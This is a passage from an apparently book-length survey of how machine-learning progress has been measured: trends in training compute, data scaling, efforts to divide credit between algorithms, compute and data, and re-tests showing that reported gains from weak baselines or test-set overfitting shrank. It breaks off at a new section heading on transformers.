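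The claim of human parity is less certain than the machine's error rate. The test has a little over 21,000 words, so a lead of 0.1 percentage points is about 20 words. Xiong and colleagues measured human performance by including the test recordings in a weekly batch of work for a commercial transcription company, without telling anyone that they were special. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected the result. This is a fair test of ordinary professional work, but people can do better when they take more care. Earlier researchers had found error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% for extremely careful transcription of similar calls, and 9.6% for quick transcription. Researchers had also quoted a human error rate of 4% for years, but its source was a "personal communication" that Xiong and colleagues could not trace.

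IBM researchers reduced the machine error rate to 5.5% the following year but still rejected the claim. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they reported that expert transcribers asked for high-quality work made fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers had. By 2017, machines had matched routine commercial transcription of these calls, but probably not the best human transcription. Either way, the machine error rate had fallen from roughly 20% to 5.5%.

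### How fast training compute grew

The 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs, which Hernandez and Brown used in their estimate of effective compute, comes from a 2018 OpenAI analysis that compared AlexNet with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go in 2017. At that rate, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than tenfold a year. Faster chips explain only part of the growth. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the results OpenAI examined used one to eight graphics cards, each rated at 1 to 2 trillion FLOP per second. Between 2014 and 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 cards, each rated at 5 to 10 trillion. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, soon objected that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable.

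Epoch AI's 2022 study, led by Jaime Sevilla, covered 123 milestone systems going back to 1952, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original analysis. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, improve on earlier results and be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. The researchers estimated training compute using OpenAI's two methods and counted only the final training run, leaving out failed attempts and experiments with settings. They expected most estimates to be right to within a factor of about two. To see how much such errors affected the trend, they refitted it 1,000 times, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 and resampling the systems.

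| Study and systems | Period | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) | 1.5× |
| Epoch AI, excluding very large models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 4.3× |
| Epoch AI, very large models | late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | 2.3× |
| OpenAI, largest runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |

The speed-up in the growth of training compute around 2010 is the firmest result. At the old pace, doubling about every 20 months, training compute would have grown about 12-fold in six years. It doubled every six months instead, and grew about 4,000-fold. The growth rate is almost the same if the new period starts in 2012, the year of AlexNet. Epoch AI preferred 2010, partly because leading speech researchers had turned to deep networks before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition.

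The separate trend for very large models is less certain. It begins with AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from late 2015, about 100 times above the trend for other systems. Epoch AI's researchers picked out these models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that matched their selection. They said they were not confident in the distinction, although other reasonable thresholds gave similar doubling times of 10 to 12 months.

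This line is also their main explanation for why OpenAI's figure was so high. When they fitted a single trend to their own data from AlexNet to AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. But a few companies began to spend far more than everyone else during that period, and a single trend fitted across the sudden jump makes it look like steady, rapid growth. The 3.4-month doubling time did not hold in the years that followed. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, took only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have implied an increase of several hundredfold. There may also have been only one trend all along, which slowed after 2017.

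Both studies describe how much compute prominent projects used, but an important result can require much less. By OpenAI's estimates, training DQN, which learned to play video games, took about one two-hundredth as much compute as training AlexNet. A 2014 translation system that learned which source words were most relevant to each word of its output took only about three times as much as AlexNet.

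### Training on 300 million images

While computing power grew, the standard image dataset stayed the same size. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* that researchers were still training 101-layer networks on the same set of about a million images used to train AlexNet. Sun and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained networks on 300 million images instead. No one could check that many labels by hand, so an algorithm assigned them using text from web pages, links between pages and the behaviour of search users. About 20% of the labels were wrong, and some pictures of tortoise-shell glasses, for instance, were labelled "tortoise".

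The team trained a 101-layer residual network on these images and then on ImageNet. Its first guess was correct 79.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the same design trained on ImageNet alone, and its top-5 error was 5.3% instead of 6.1%. Training on about 250 times as many images therefore removed roughly an eighth of the top-5 errors, whereas the contest's winning error had fallen by more than three quarters between 2012 and 2015 with no extra images. The benefit was larger for object detection, where the score on a standard benchmark rose from 34.3 to 37.4.

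The team also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images to test the effect of the amount of data. Detection scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images and were still rising at 300 million, much as Banko and Brill had found for text. The larger number of categories explained little of the gain. With 30 million images, a network trained on 18,000 categories scored 31.9, and one trained on about 1,000 scored 31.2.

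However, the curve does not isolate the effect of data. Sun and colleagues compared the networks after four passes through each subset, so the network with 300 million images had also received 30 times as much training as the one with 10 million. Longer training improved the detection score even on the same images, from 35.0 after 1.3 passes through the full set to 36.8 after four. Some of the apparent benefit of data therefore came from extra compute. A second error made data look less useful, because the team used training settings that researchers had developed for about a million images. The team had no time to search for better settings, since a single run of four passes took two months on 50 graphics cards.

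Larger networks also gained more from the extra images, which added about 1.9 points to the detection score of a 50-layer network and 3 points to that of a 152-layer one. An earlier group had seen detection scores level off with 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Sun and colleagues suspected that this was mainly because the group had used older, smaller networks, though the Flickr images were also less varied and had noisier labels.

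## First attempts to divide the credit between algorithms, computing power and data

Researchers tried to divide the credit for progress in older kinds of programs before they tried it for neural networks. The older kinds are easier to compare because, for example, an old chess program can still play against a new one on the same computer.

### Evidence from the rest of computing

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compiled records of progress in logic problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, planning problems and machine learning. Where the records allowed a comparison, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, so algorithms accounted for roughly a third to a half of the total gain.

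Some of these estimates rest on subtraction. For four decades, the best chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, where a wider gap between two players means a higher chance that the stronger one wins. Grace looked for evidence of how many points faster hardware was worth, and credited the rest to software. The split depends heavily on the value assigned to hardware. By a 1991 estimate, making a computer six times faster was worth about 200 points. At that rate, hardware would explain all the progress between 1978 and 1989 and software none, which Grace considered implausible.

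Running old and new programs on both old and new machines avoids the subtraction. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* describes how Koch and colleagues did this for software that finds the best plan under a set of constraints. Over about 20 years, hardware became about 20 times faster. Algorithms became 9 times faster for simpler problems and 50 times faster for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed 42% of the total speedup for the simpler problems and 57% for the whole-number problems.

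Grace warned that people tend to report on the algorithms that are improving fastest. In contests for programs that solve logic problems, performance rose by 5% to 15% a year, but it rose much faster on problems that researchers picked afterwards.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson reduced this bias by studying 113 families of algorithms that textbook authors considered important. A family contains all the methods for one task, such as sorting a list. For each family, they worked out how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n, and how much later methods slowed that growth. If one method takes n² steps and a later one takes n, the gain is a thousandfold for a thousand items and a millionfold for a million.

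| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Rates of improvement varied widely around the medians. Just under half of the families barely improved even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced a method whose running time grew exponentially. Progress within a family also came in rare, large jumps, whereas hardware improved smoothly. Sherry and Thompson covered only methods that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes neural networks. Still, their results are a reason to distrust any general rate of algorithmic progress based on a few famous cases. They also show that scale-dependent innovations are common outside machine learning.

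For machine learning itself, Grace could not separate algorithms from hardware. Percentage accuracy was rising more and more slowly on many tasks, although some vision tasks had recently sped up. AI Impacts, a research group that hosts a summary of the findings, added that people had generally seen faster progress in machine learning by 2017. Grace also reprinted a 2013 email in which Yann LeCun, who had led the work on LeNet, explained AlexNet's success by saying that fast training on graphics cards had let the team spend eight months trying tricks and settings. By this account, faster computing helped the team find a better algorithm, and that part of the improvement would count as a software gain in a simple subtraction.

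### Retraining later networks to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown measured the 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet using a target top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, the score of a public re-implementation of AlexNet. They built the later networks mostly from public code, with the suggested settings, and counted the passes through the images each one needed to reach the target. All the networks used the same 1.28 million images, so the comparison depends only on the number of passes multiplied by the operations per image.

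| Network | Year | Passes needed | Billion operations per image | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

EfficientNet-b0 reduced the required compute by a factor of (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or about 44. GoogLeNet used more than twice as many operations per image as AlexNet but needed far fewer passes through the training data, while ShuffleNet mainly reduced the operations in each pass. A line fitted to the record-holders shows the required compute halving every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient.

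VGG-11, a 2014 design, needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to match AlexNet's accuracy, though its own final accuracy was higher. ResNet-50 needed a little less than half of AlexNet's compute. It was larger than the task required, and when Hernandez and Brown shrank it, its efficiency rose 2.1-fold. In their judgment, the overall gain came from several changes, including sparser connections, shortcuts that let signals skip layers, and batch normalization, which rescales the values passing between layers. They did not test each change separately.

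The 44-fold figure is also sensitive to small choices. In the usual training settings, the size of each parameter adjustment drops tenfold after 30 passes, and many networks reached the target at exactly the 31st pass. Hernandez and Brown made the decrease gradual, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing the final accuracy. AlexNet, the starting point for the comparison, reached 78.8% after 62 passes and gained only 0.3 points in the remaining 28. If its training had stopped at 62 passes, the overall gain would have been 30-fold. The halving time would have been less than two months longer, so the estimated rate of improvement is less sensitive to this choice than the total.

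A more serious problem is that a fixed target can be too easy or too hard. If the target is easy, as AlexNet's accuracy was by 2019, an old design can reach it with a little more compute, so later designs look only slightly better. An old design may never reach a hard target, and then the measured gain has no limit. Developers also tuned the later networks for final accuracy rather than for reaching 79.1% quickly, which makes the measured gain too small. Most importantly, the method leaves out any compute that AlexNet itself saved compared with earlier methods.

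Hernandez and Brown, however, counted only the compute of EfficientNet's final training run and left out the automated search through many possible designs that produced it. This omission makes the efficiency gain look larger.

They expected the rate to depend strongly on the target, and were surprised that the compute needed to match ResNet-50's accuracy halved every 17 months. Other tasks gave faster rates. A fifth of the way through its training run, the 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, which implies a halving time of about six months. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at Go a year later with about 8 times less compute. The translation and Go rates each come from a single pair of systems, and both Go systems came from the same company, so these rates are much weaker evidence than the image results.

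### Dividing an improvement between two causes

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt and improved a network that LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989 for reading handwritten postcode digits. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images appear to be lost, so Karpathy made substitutes from the MNIST digit dataset. The rebuilt network made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test images, compared with 102 in the original paper.

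Karpathy then added modern methods one after another. Switching to a different measure of error left 87 mistakes, slightly more than before. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters cut them to 72. Training on copies of the images shifted by up to one pixel cut them to 43, and dropout and a simpler function inside each unit cut them to 32. Together, these changes removed about 60% of the mistakes with the same set of images.

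Karpathy also tried a larger training set of 50,000 images, with the old methods and with the new ones:

| Mistakes on 2,007 test images | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

The two changes together removed 58 mistakes, but the credit due to methods and to data depends on which is assumed to improve first, and neither order is more correct. If the methods improve first, they remove 50 mistakes and the data removes the remaining 8. If the data grows first, it removes 28 and the methods remove 30.

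We can settle this with Shapley values, a tool from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every possible order. Methods get credit for removing (50 + 30) / 2 = 40 mistakes and data for removing (8 + 28) / 2 = 18, which makes their shares 69% and 31%. Shapley shares always add up to 100%, unlike the shares we get by asking what AlexNet would have lost without each of its inputs. But the averaging is a convention for splitting a joint gain fairly, and different starting and end points would give different shares.

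This example also leaves out a third cause, longer training. With modern methods, Karpathy made 80 passes through the small training set instead of 23, which almost quadrupled the training time. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* wrongly describes the gain from modern methods as needing no additional compute. With the old methods and 50,000 images, the network made 100 passes and processed about 30 times as many examples as before. Longer training alone did little for the original network. It helped once the shifted images and dropout had made the training set harder to memorise, so part of the 69% is due to methods and compute together.

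Some modern methods did not help. A miniature vision transformer, a design that works well in large image models, did worse than the old convolutional design at the same size. Karpathy expected any further large gain to require a bigger network and therefore a faster computer.

### A formula fitted to 124 image models

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide the credit for progress on ImageNet. They fitted a formula to predict what each combination of old and new inputs would have achieved, because they could not test every combination directly, as Karpathy had done on a small scale.

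Their dataset listed the accuracy, year, number of training images and estimated training compute of 124 image models. They took the results from the original publications and left out re-implementations, which may benefit from newer software. They also left out designs found by automated search, such as EfficientNet.

The formula predicts top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first guess is right. It multiplies a term for compute by a term for data:

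**accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))**

**C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute / AlexNet's compute)**

**D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images / 1.28 million)**

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero, and the predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%. Ten times as much compute would raise the first term to 0.78 and the accuracy to 66%. Because the two terms are multiplied, a shortage of either input limits accuracy. With AlexNet's images and the methods of 2012, no amount of compute could raise accuracy above 86%.

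The formula uses the year as a stand-in for algorithms, so any improvement from one year to the next that compute and images don't explain counts as algorithmic progress. Compute-augmenting progress raises C, as if the developer had more compute, and data-augmenting progress raises D, as if there were more images. One year adds 0.159 to C, the same as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8, so the compute needed for the same performance halves about every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamplings of the 124 models, the average was nine months. A year of data-augmenting progress was equivalent to having about 35% more images, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero.

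To divide the credit between two models, they started from the earlier one's year, compute and images and switched these to the later one's values in all six possible orders, then averaged each input's contribution. They did this for eleven pairs of models, including these:

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no increase |
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no increase |
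| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Across all eleven pairs, algorithms accounted for 25% to 71% of the improvement and compute for 29% to 50%. Data accounted for 12% to 28% in the pairs where the training set had grown. Epoch AI summarizes this as about 45% each for compute and algorithms and 10% for data. In every pair, algorithmic progress that made more efficient use of compute contributed at least four times as much to the improvement as progress that made more efficient use of data.

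Much of the variation between pairs of models reflects real differences in how developers improved them. ResNet-50 was trained on the same images as AlexNet, so data cannot explain any of its lead. BiT-L and ViT-e, two later and much larger models, used far more images and compute than the residual networks. Algorithms mattered most early in the decade and compute mattered most later, a change that a single set of percentages for the whole decade would hide.

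The halving time is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Over five years, that range corresponds to a saving of anywhere from fivefold to about 33,000-fold. The estimate is imprecise because the dataset is small, most of its models are recent, and many papers do not report training compute. Later models also tend to use more compute, so the effects of time and compute are hard to separate. Very different values of the formula's constants fitted the 124 models almost equally well, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to rule out extreme values in advance to get a stable answer. They also assumed a constant rate of progress, because they had too little data to detect a change in it.

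Hernandez and Brown's 16 months lies well inside this interval, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the gap partly to the easy target, but their estimates for fixed targets do not support this very well. They found halving times of 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60%, which is close to AlexNet's, and 6.7 months for 80%. The halving time dropped sharply only at 88%, to 0.67 months. By their formula, a 2012 method trained on ImageNet alone could never reach 88%, so a comparison at that level has little meaning. The studies also selected different models, and one retrained them while the other used published results. These differences probably explain more of the gap.

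Using the year to represent algorithms can also make the effect of growing compute look like algorithmic progress. Some innovations help more at larger scale, so they become more valuable each year as compute grows, even if nobody invents anything new. Epoch AI later studied language models with a similar method, which has the same weakness. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this effect may account for much of what such formulas record as steady algorithmic progress.

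### How much practice a program needs

Practice can be scarcer than compute. A robot that learns by trial and error needs practice, which takes time and can damage the machine. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) therefore asked how quickly the amount of practice programs need had fallen. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward, and a sample is one step of experience, such as a frame of a video game. Like Hernandez and Brown, Dorner fixed a target score, but counted the samples needed to reach it, using published training curves without retraining anything.

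On 57 Atari video games, the amount of practice needed to match the DQN program halved every 11 months. The halving time was 10 to 18 months when the target was another early program. For simulated bodies that learn to run or balance, the halving time was 5 to 24 months when the program received exact positions and speeds, and 4 to 9 months when it worked from images, though the range for images covers only a few years of results. Dorner points out that if the trend on one walking task continued, a program would learn the task from a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

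Despite these savings, developers used more practice. Between 2015 and the end of the decade, the largest Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game (39 days of play at 60 frames a second) to 90 billion (nearly 48 years), a 450-fold increase. The best typical score doubled about every 12 months when developers could use any number of frames, and every 23 months among programs limited to 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from more practice, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute together. This split is approximate because the score trends rest on few results.

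Changes to settings also make the credit hard to divide here. Researchers retuned a 2017 program called Rainbow and cut the practice it needed on a smaller set of games by a factor of more than ten, with no new idea about how to learn. The retuned program updated its network more often for each frame, and one version used 32 times as much compute per frame. Even with a tenfold saving in frames, that version's total training compute would roughly triple. The retuning is therefore a large algorithmic gain when measured by the amount of practice needed, but a loss when measured in FLOP.

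## Reported gains that shrank when other researchers checked them

The ImageNet formula relied on scores that each model's developers had published. Developers also choose which older method to compare a new one with, and how much effort to put into making the older one work. If the older method is weak or gets too little effort, the published gain is too large. Between 2009 and 2020, researchers in several fields re-tested published methods on more equal terms, and much of the reported progress shrank or vanished.

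### Search engines

Researchers test search programs on collections from TREC, a yearly evaluation run by the US standards agency. Each collection has documents, queries and people's judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. The usual score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the results.

In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) gathered the scores published on these collections between 1998 and 2008. They covered 108 papers from two leading conferences, according to their workshop paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*. Dozens of these papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, yet the scores showed no upward trend over the decade. Researchers had generally compared their new methods with weak older systems, or baselines, many of which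 scored below the median system originally entered in TREC. On one collection, the free search program Terrier scored 0.248, which beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

In *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?* (2009), Armstrong and colleagues also tested search systems directly, because looking only at papers could miss progress in the systems themselves. They ran five public systems, in 17 configurations, on nine collections from 1994 to 2005, and used the results to judge how hard each collection was. They found no overall improvement in either the median or the best TREC entries.

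The survey of papers was somewhat too harsh. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, pointed out that the best TREC entries often used long descriptions of what the user wanted, while many later researchers used only short queries. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared only short-query results, they found that later researchers had beaten the best original entry more than once on every collection they replotted, and that most published results beat it on two collections. But they agreed that weak baselines were misleading. They applied six methods for making search results more varied to 71 TREC entries, and found that a significant gain over a weak system was a poor guide to the gain over a strong one, and that some strong systems got worse.

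Neural networks did not fix the problem at first. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) examined 109 papers with results on a TREC collection from 2004. In 60% of them, the best result was worse than a standard method with its default settings. The highest score dated from 2009. Yang and colleagues then added five neural ranking models to a well-tuned standard system, and only one, DRMM, improved it significantly. DRMM's inventors had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279, but on the stronger system the score rose about half as much, from 0.303 to 0.315.

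### Language models before the transformer

The LSTM dates from 1997. By 2017 researchers had proposed several replacements, including the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) re-tested these two designs and the LSTM on three collections of text. They gave each design the same number of parameters and used the same automatic program to choose its settings. The program ran about 1,500 trials for one LSTM.

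The table gives perplexity, where lower is better, on two of the collections. All the networks have 24 to 28 million parameters.

| Design | Penn Treebank, as published by 2016 | Penn Treebank, re-tuned | WikiText-2, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. On the third collection, it tied with the highway network, and neither matched the best published result, probably because Melis and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as long. In an independent study, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), a plain LSTM also beat the newer designs, reaching 57.3 on Penn Treebank.

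Results on WikiText-2 show how much unequal tuning can matter. Researchers had commonly reused settings chosen for Penn Treebank, and an LSTM with such settings had a perplexity of 76.3 on WikiText-2. The re-tuned NAS model was 6.5 points better than that LSTM but 3.9 points worse than an LSTM with settings chosen for WikiText-2.

Language models were still improving. A large LSTM had a perplexity of 78.4 on Penn Treebank in 2014, and the later fall to 58.3 came from better training methods and settings rather than from replacing the LSTM. When Melis and colleagues removed one recent form of dropout, perplexity rose from 58.3 to 64.5. The gain was algorithmic progress, but researchers had credited too much of it to new designs.

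### Recommendations and similar photographs

Recommender systems predict which films, songs or articles a person will want. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 papers that proposed neural networks for this task at four leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven, because the others lacked working code or usable data. They compared these seven with simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, and tried 35 settings for each simple method.

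Six of the seven neural networks often lost to simple methods. On one dataset, a program that recommended the most popular items to everyone put the right item in its top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural network. The seventh network, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%, but it did not consistently beat a linear model from 2011. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a larger study, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

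Weak baselines can spread from paper to paper. The paper that introduced CVAE, one of the seven networks, compared it with an earlier network, CDL. CVAE did always outperform CDL, but a simple method beat both in most tests. Each paper in a series can report a real gain over the one before, even if all their methods perform worse than one that nobody included in the comparisons.

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found a similar problem in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar photographs close together. Researchers had proposed many training objectives, the formulas used to score the network's placements during training, and often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the 2006 "contrastive" objective. Musgrave and colleagues tested 14 methods (13 objectives, and one objective combined with a way of choosing training examples)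 on three datasets. They used the same network throughout, tuned every objective without using the test photographs, and averaged the results of ten training runs. The scores below are the share of photographs whose nearest neighbour showed the same kind of object.

| Photographs | Contrastive objective, 2006 | Best objective from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
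| Products sold online | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Gains of three or four points on cars and products are useful but far from a doubling. Much of the claimed advance came from comparing new objectives with poor versions of the old ones. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the old objectives' low scores to a 2016 paper whose program compared only half as many pairs of photographs as there were photographs in a batch, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. Later researchers mostly copied the low scores instead of running the old objectives themselves.

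Some researchers had also changed the underlying network. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet-50, while competing methods used GoogLeNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet-50 scored 48.7% on the birds, compared with 41.1% for GoogLeNet.

Testing every method under the same conditions can still underrate a method that needs different ones. Musgrave and colleagues used batches of 32 photographs, and one of the weaker objectives improved significantly with batches of 256.

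### Lucky runs and worn-out test sets

Training usually starts from random parameter values, so two runs with identical settings give different scores. Melis and colleagues estimated this variation at about 0.4 points of perplexity on Penn Treebank. If we treat 0.4 as the standard deviation of a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.6 points, better than a typical run. A researcher who compares the best of ten runs of a new method with one run of an old method will on average find a gain of about 0.6 points even if the methods are equally good. Melis and colleagues concluded that a gap of 1.0 was large enough to trust.

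Researchers can also tune a method to the test set. They are supposed to choose settings on separate examples and keep the test set for the end. In metric learning, most researchers instead checked the test score during training and reported the highest one. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in the code for two of the seven networks they tested.

Even when the test answers are secret, a researcher can fit a program to them by scoring it repeatedly, because keeping every change that raises the score means keeping some that were only lucky. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, guards against this by showing public scores on one part of the test data and using another part for the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting Higgs bosons in which a team that had tuned its program to raise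 the public score led the public ranking but finished eighth.

Such cases seem to be exceptions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final scores across 120 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting (adapting to particular examples in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones). *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review, includes some contests with large gaps between public and final scores. Overfitting is a greater risk on small tests that many people use. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in AI reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024.

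### New photographs for an old benchmark

ImageNet was an obvious place to look for this kind of overfitting, since researchers had been comparing models on the same images for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, one of the original sources, and kept to a similar upload period. They also copied the original instructions to the workers who checked the labels. They then tested more than 60 existing models, including these:

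| Model | Top-1 accuracy, original images | Top-1 accuracy, new images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every model did much worse on the new images, but the ranking hardly changed. Later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had merely adapted them to the old images. Each extra point of accuracy on the original images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. The figure was about 1.7 points for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images that Recht and colleagues replicated in the same way.

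Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts: the effect of adapting models to the old test set, a difference in difficulty between the two sets, and chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point at most. They attributed most of the rest to difficulty. When they chose the candidate photographs that workers had found easiest to recognise, accuracy was about two points higher than on the original images.

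Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained how the new set had accidentally become harder. To make the two sets equally easy, Recht and colleagues had matched their photographs on the share of about ten workers who agreed with each label. But the average Flickr photograph was harder than the average ImageNet photograph, so a high share for a Flickr photograph was more likely to be luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers, the average share was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

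The experiment is strong evidence that the improvement on ImageNet was real, although reusing the test set could still have raised every model's score by the same amount. It provides little evidence about language models, whose training text may contain the test questions.

### Consequences for estimates of progress

A weak baseline exaggerates the gain in a single paper. It does less harm to an estimate that uses each model's own score, as the ImageNet formula does, because that estimate doesn't rely on the paper's comparison. The estimated trend can still be too steep if developers tuned the older models less thoroughly. In a trend fitted to the published LSTM scores, for example, some of the progress would reflect later researchers running many more trials. Those trials also used computing power, which estimates of training compute leave out when they count only the final run.

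Multiplying together the gains from separate papers is a poor way to estimate total progress. Each gain may be inflated, and improvements often overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they tested several together.

A bias that shifts every model's accuracy by the same amount cancels out when we measure progress in percentage points, but not when we measure it by the percentage drop in errors. AlexNet trailed PNASNet by 26.4 points on the original ImageNet images and by 28.2 on the new ones, so in points the original test slightly understated the progress. But PNASNet made 61% fewer errors than AlexNet on the original images and 50% fewer on the new ones, so by that measure the original test overstated it.

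The advantage gained by choosing the best run also cancels out in comparisons if researchers always make the same number of attempts. If they go from ten attempts to a thousand, the best run's expected advantage over the average run rises from about 1.5 to 3.2 standard deviations. On Penn Treebank, that increase would lower the reported perplexity by about 0.7 points, which is much smaller than the 20-point fall between 2014 and 2017 but about as large as many differences between competing designs.

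Small errors in scores matter more once researchers convert the scores into estimates of compute. Under the ImageNet formula, a one-point error in AlexNet's accuracy changes the estimate by a factor of roughly 1.5.

Large gains are much more likely to hold up when other researchers check them. In 2018 Lin, who later helped examine the 109 search papers, criticised the "neural hype" in search. In January 2019 other researchers applied the language model BERT to ranking passages from web pages. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that scores rose by about eight points, or 30%, in less than a week, and that at least two other teams confirmed BERT's effectiveness within a few weeks. Lin recanted in *The neural hype, justified!*, written a year after the criticism and published in 2021.

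BERT combined a new design with far more training text and computation, so its success cannot be credited to scale alone. Still, gains from scale should hold up better than gains from small design changes, because careful tuning can often give an old design most of what a small change would add, as happened with the LSTM, but cannot replace what a model would learn from a thousand times more text. Adding computation without adding data brings less reliable gains. Many of the neural recommenders took days or weeks to tune on datasets of a few hundred thousand ratings and still lost to simple methods.

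## 2017 to 2022: transformers and the scaling laws

BERT, which quickly brought gains in search, was a transformer, as were GPT-2, GPT-3 and nearly every other leading language model after 2018. The design came from research on machine translation, where the best systems had mostly used LSTMs or similar networks.

### From LSTMs to transformers

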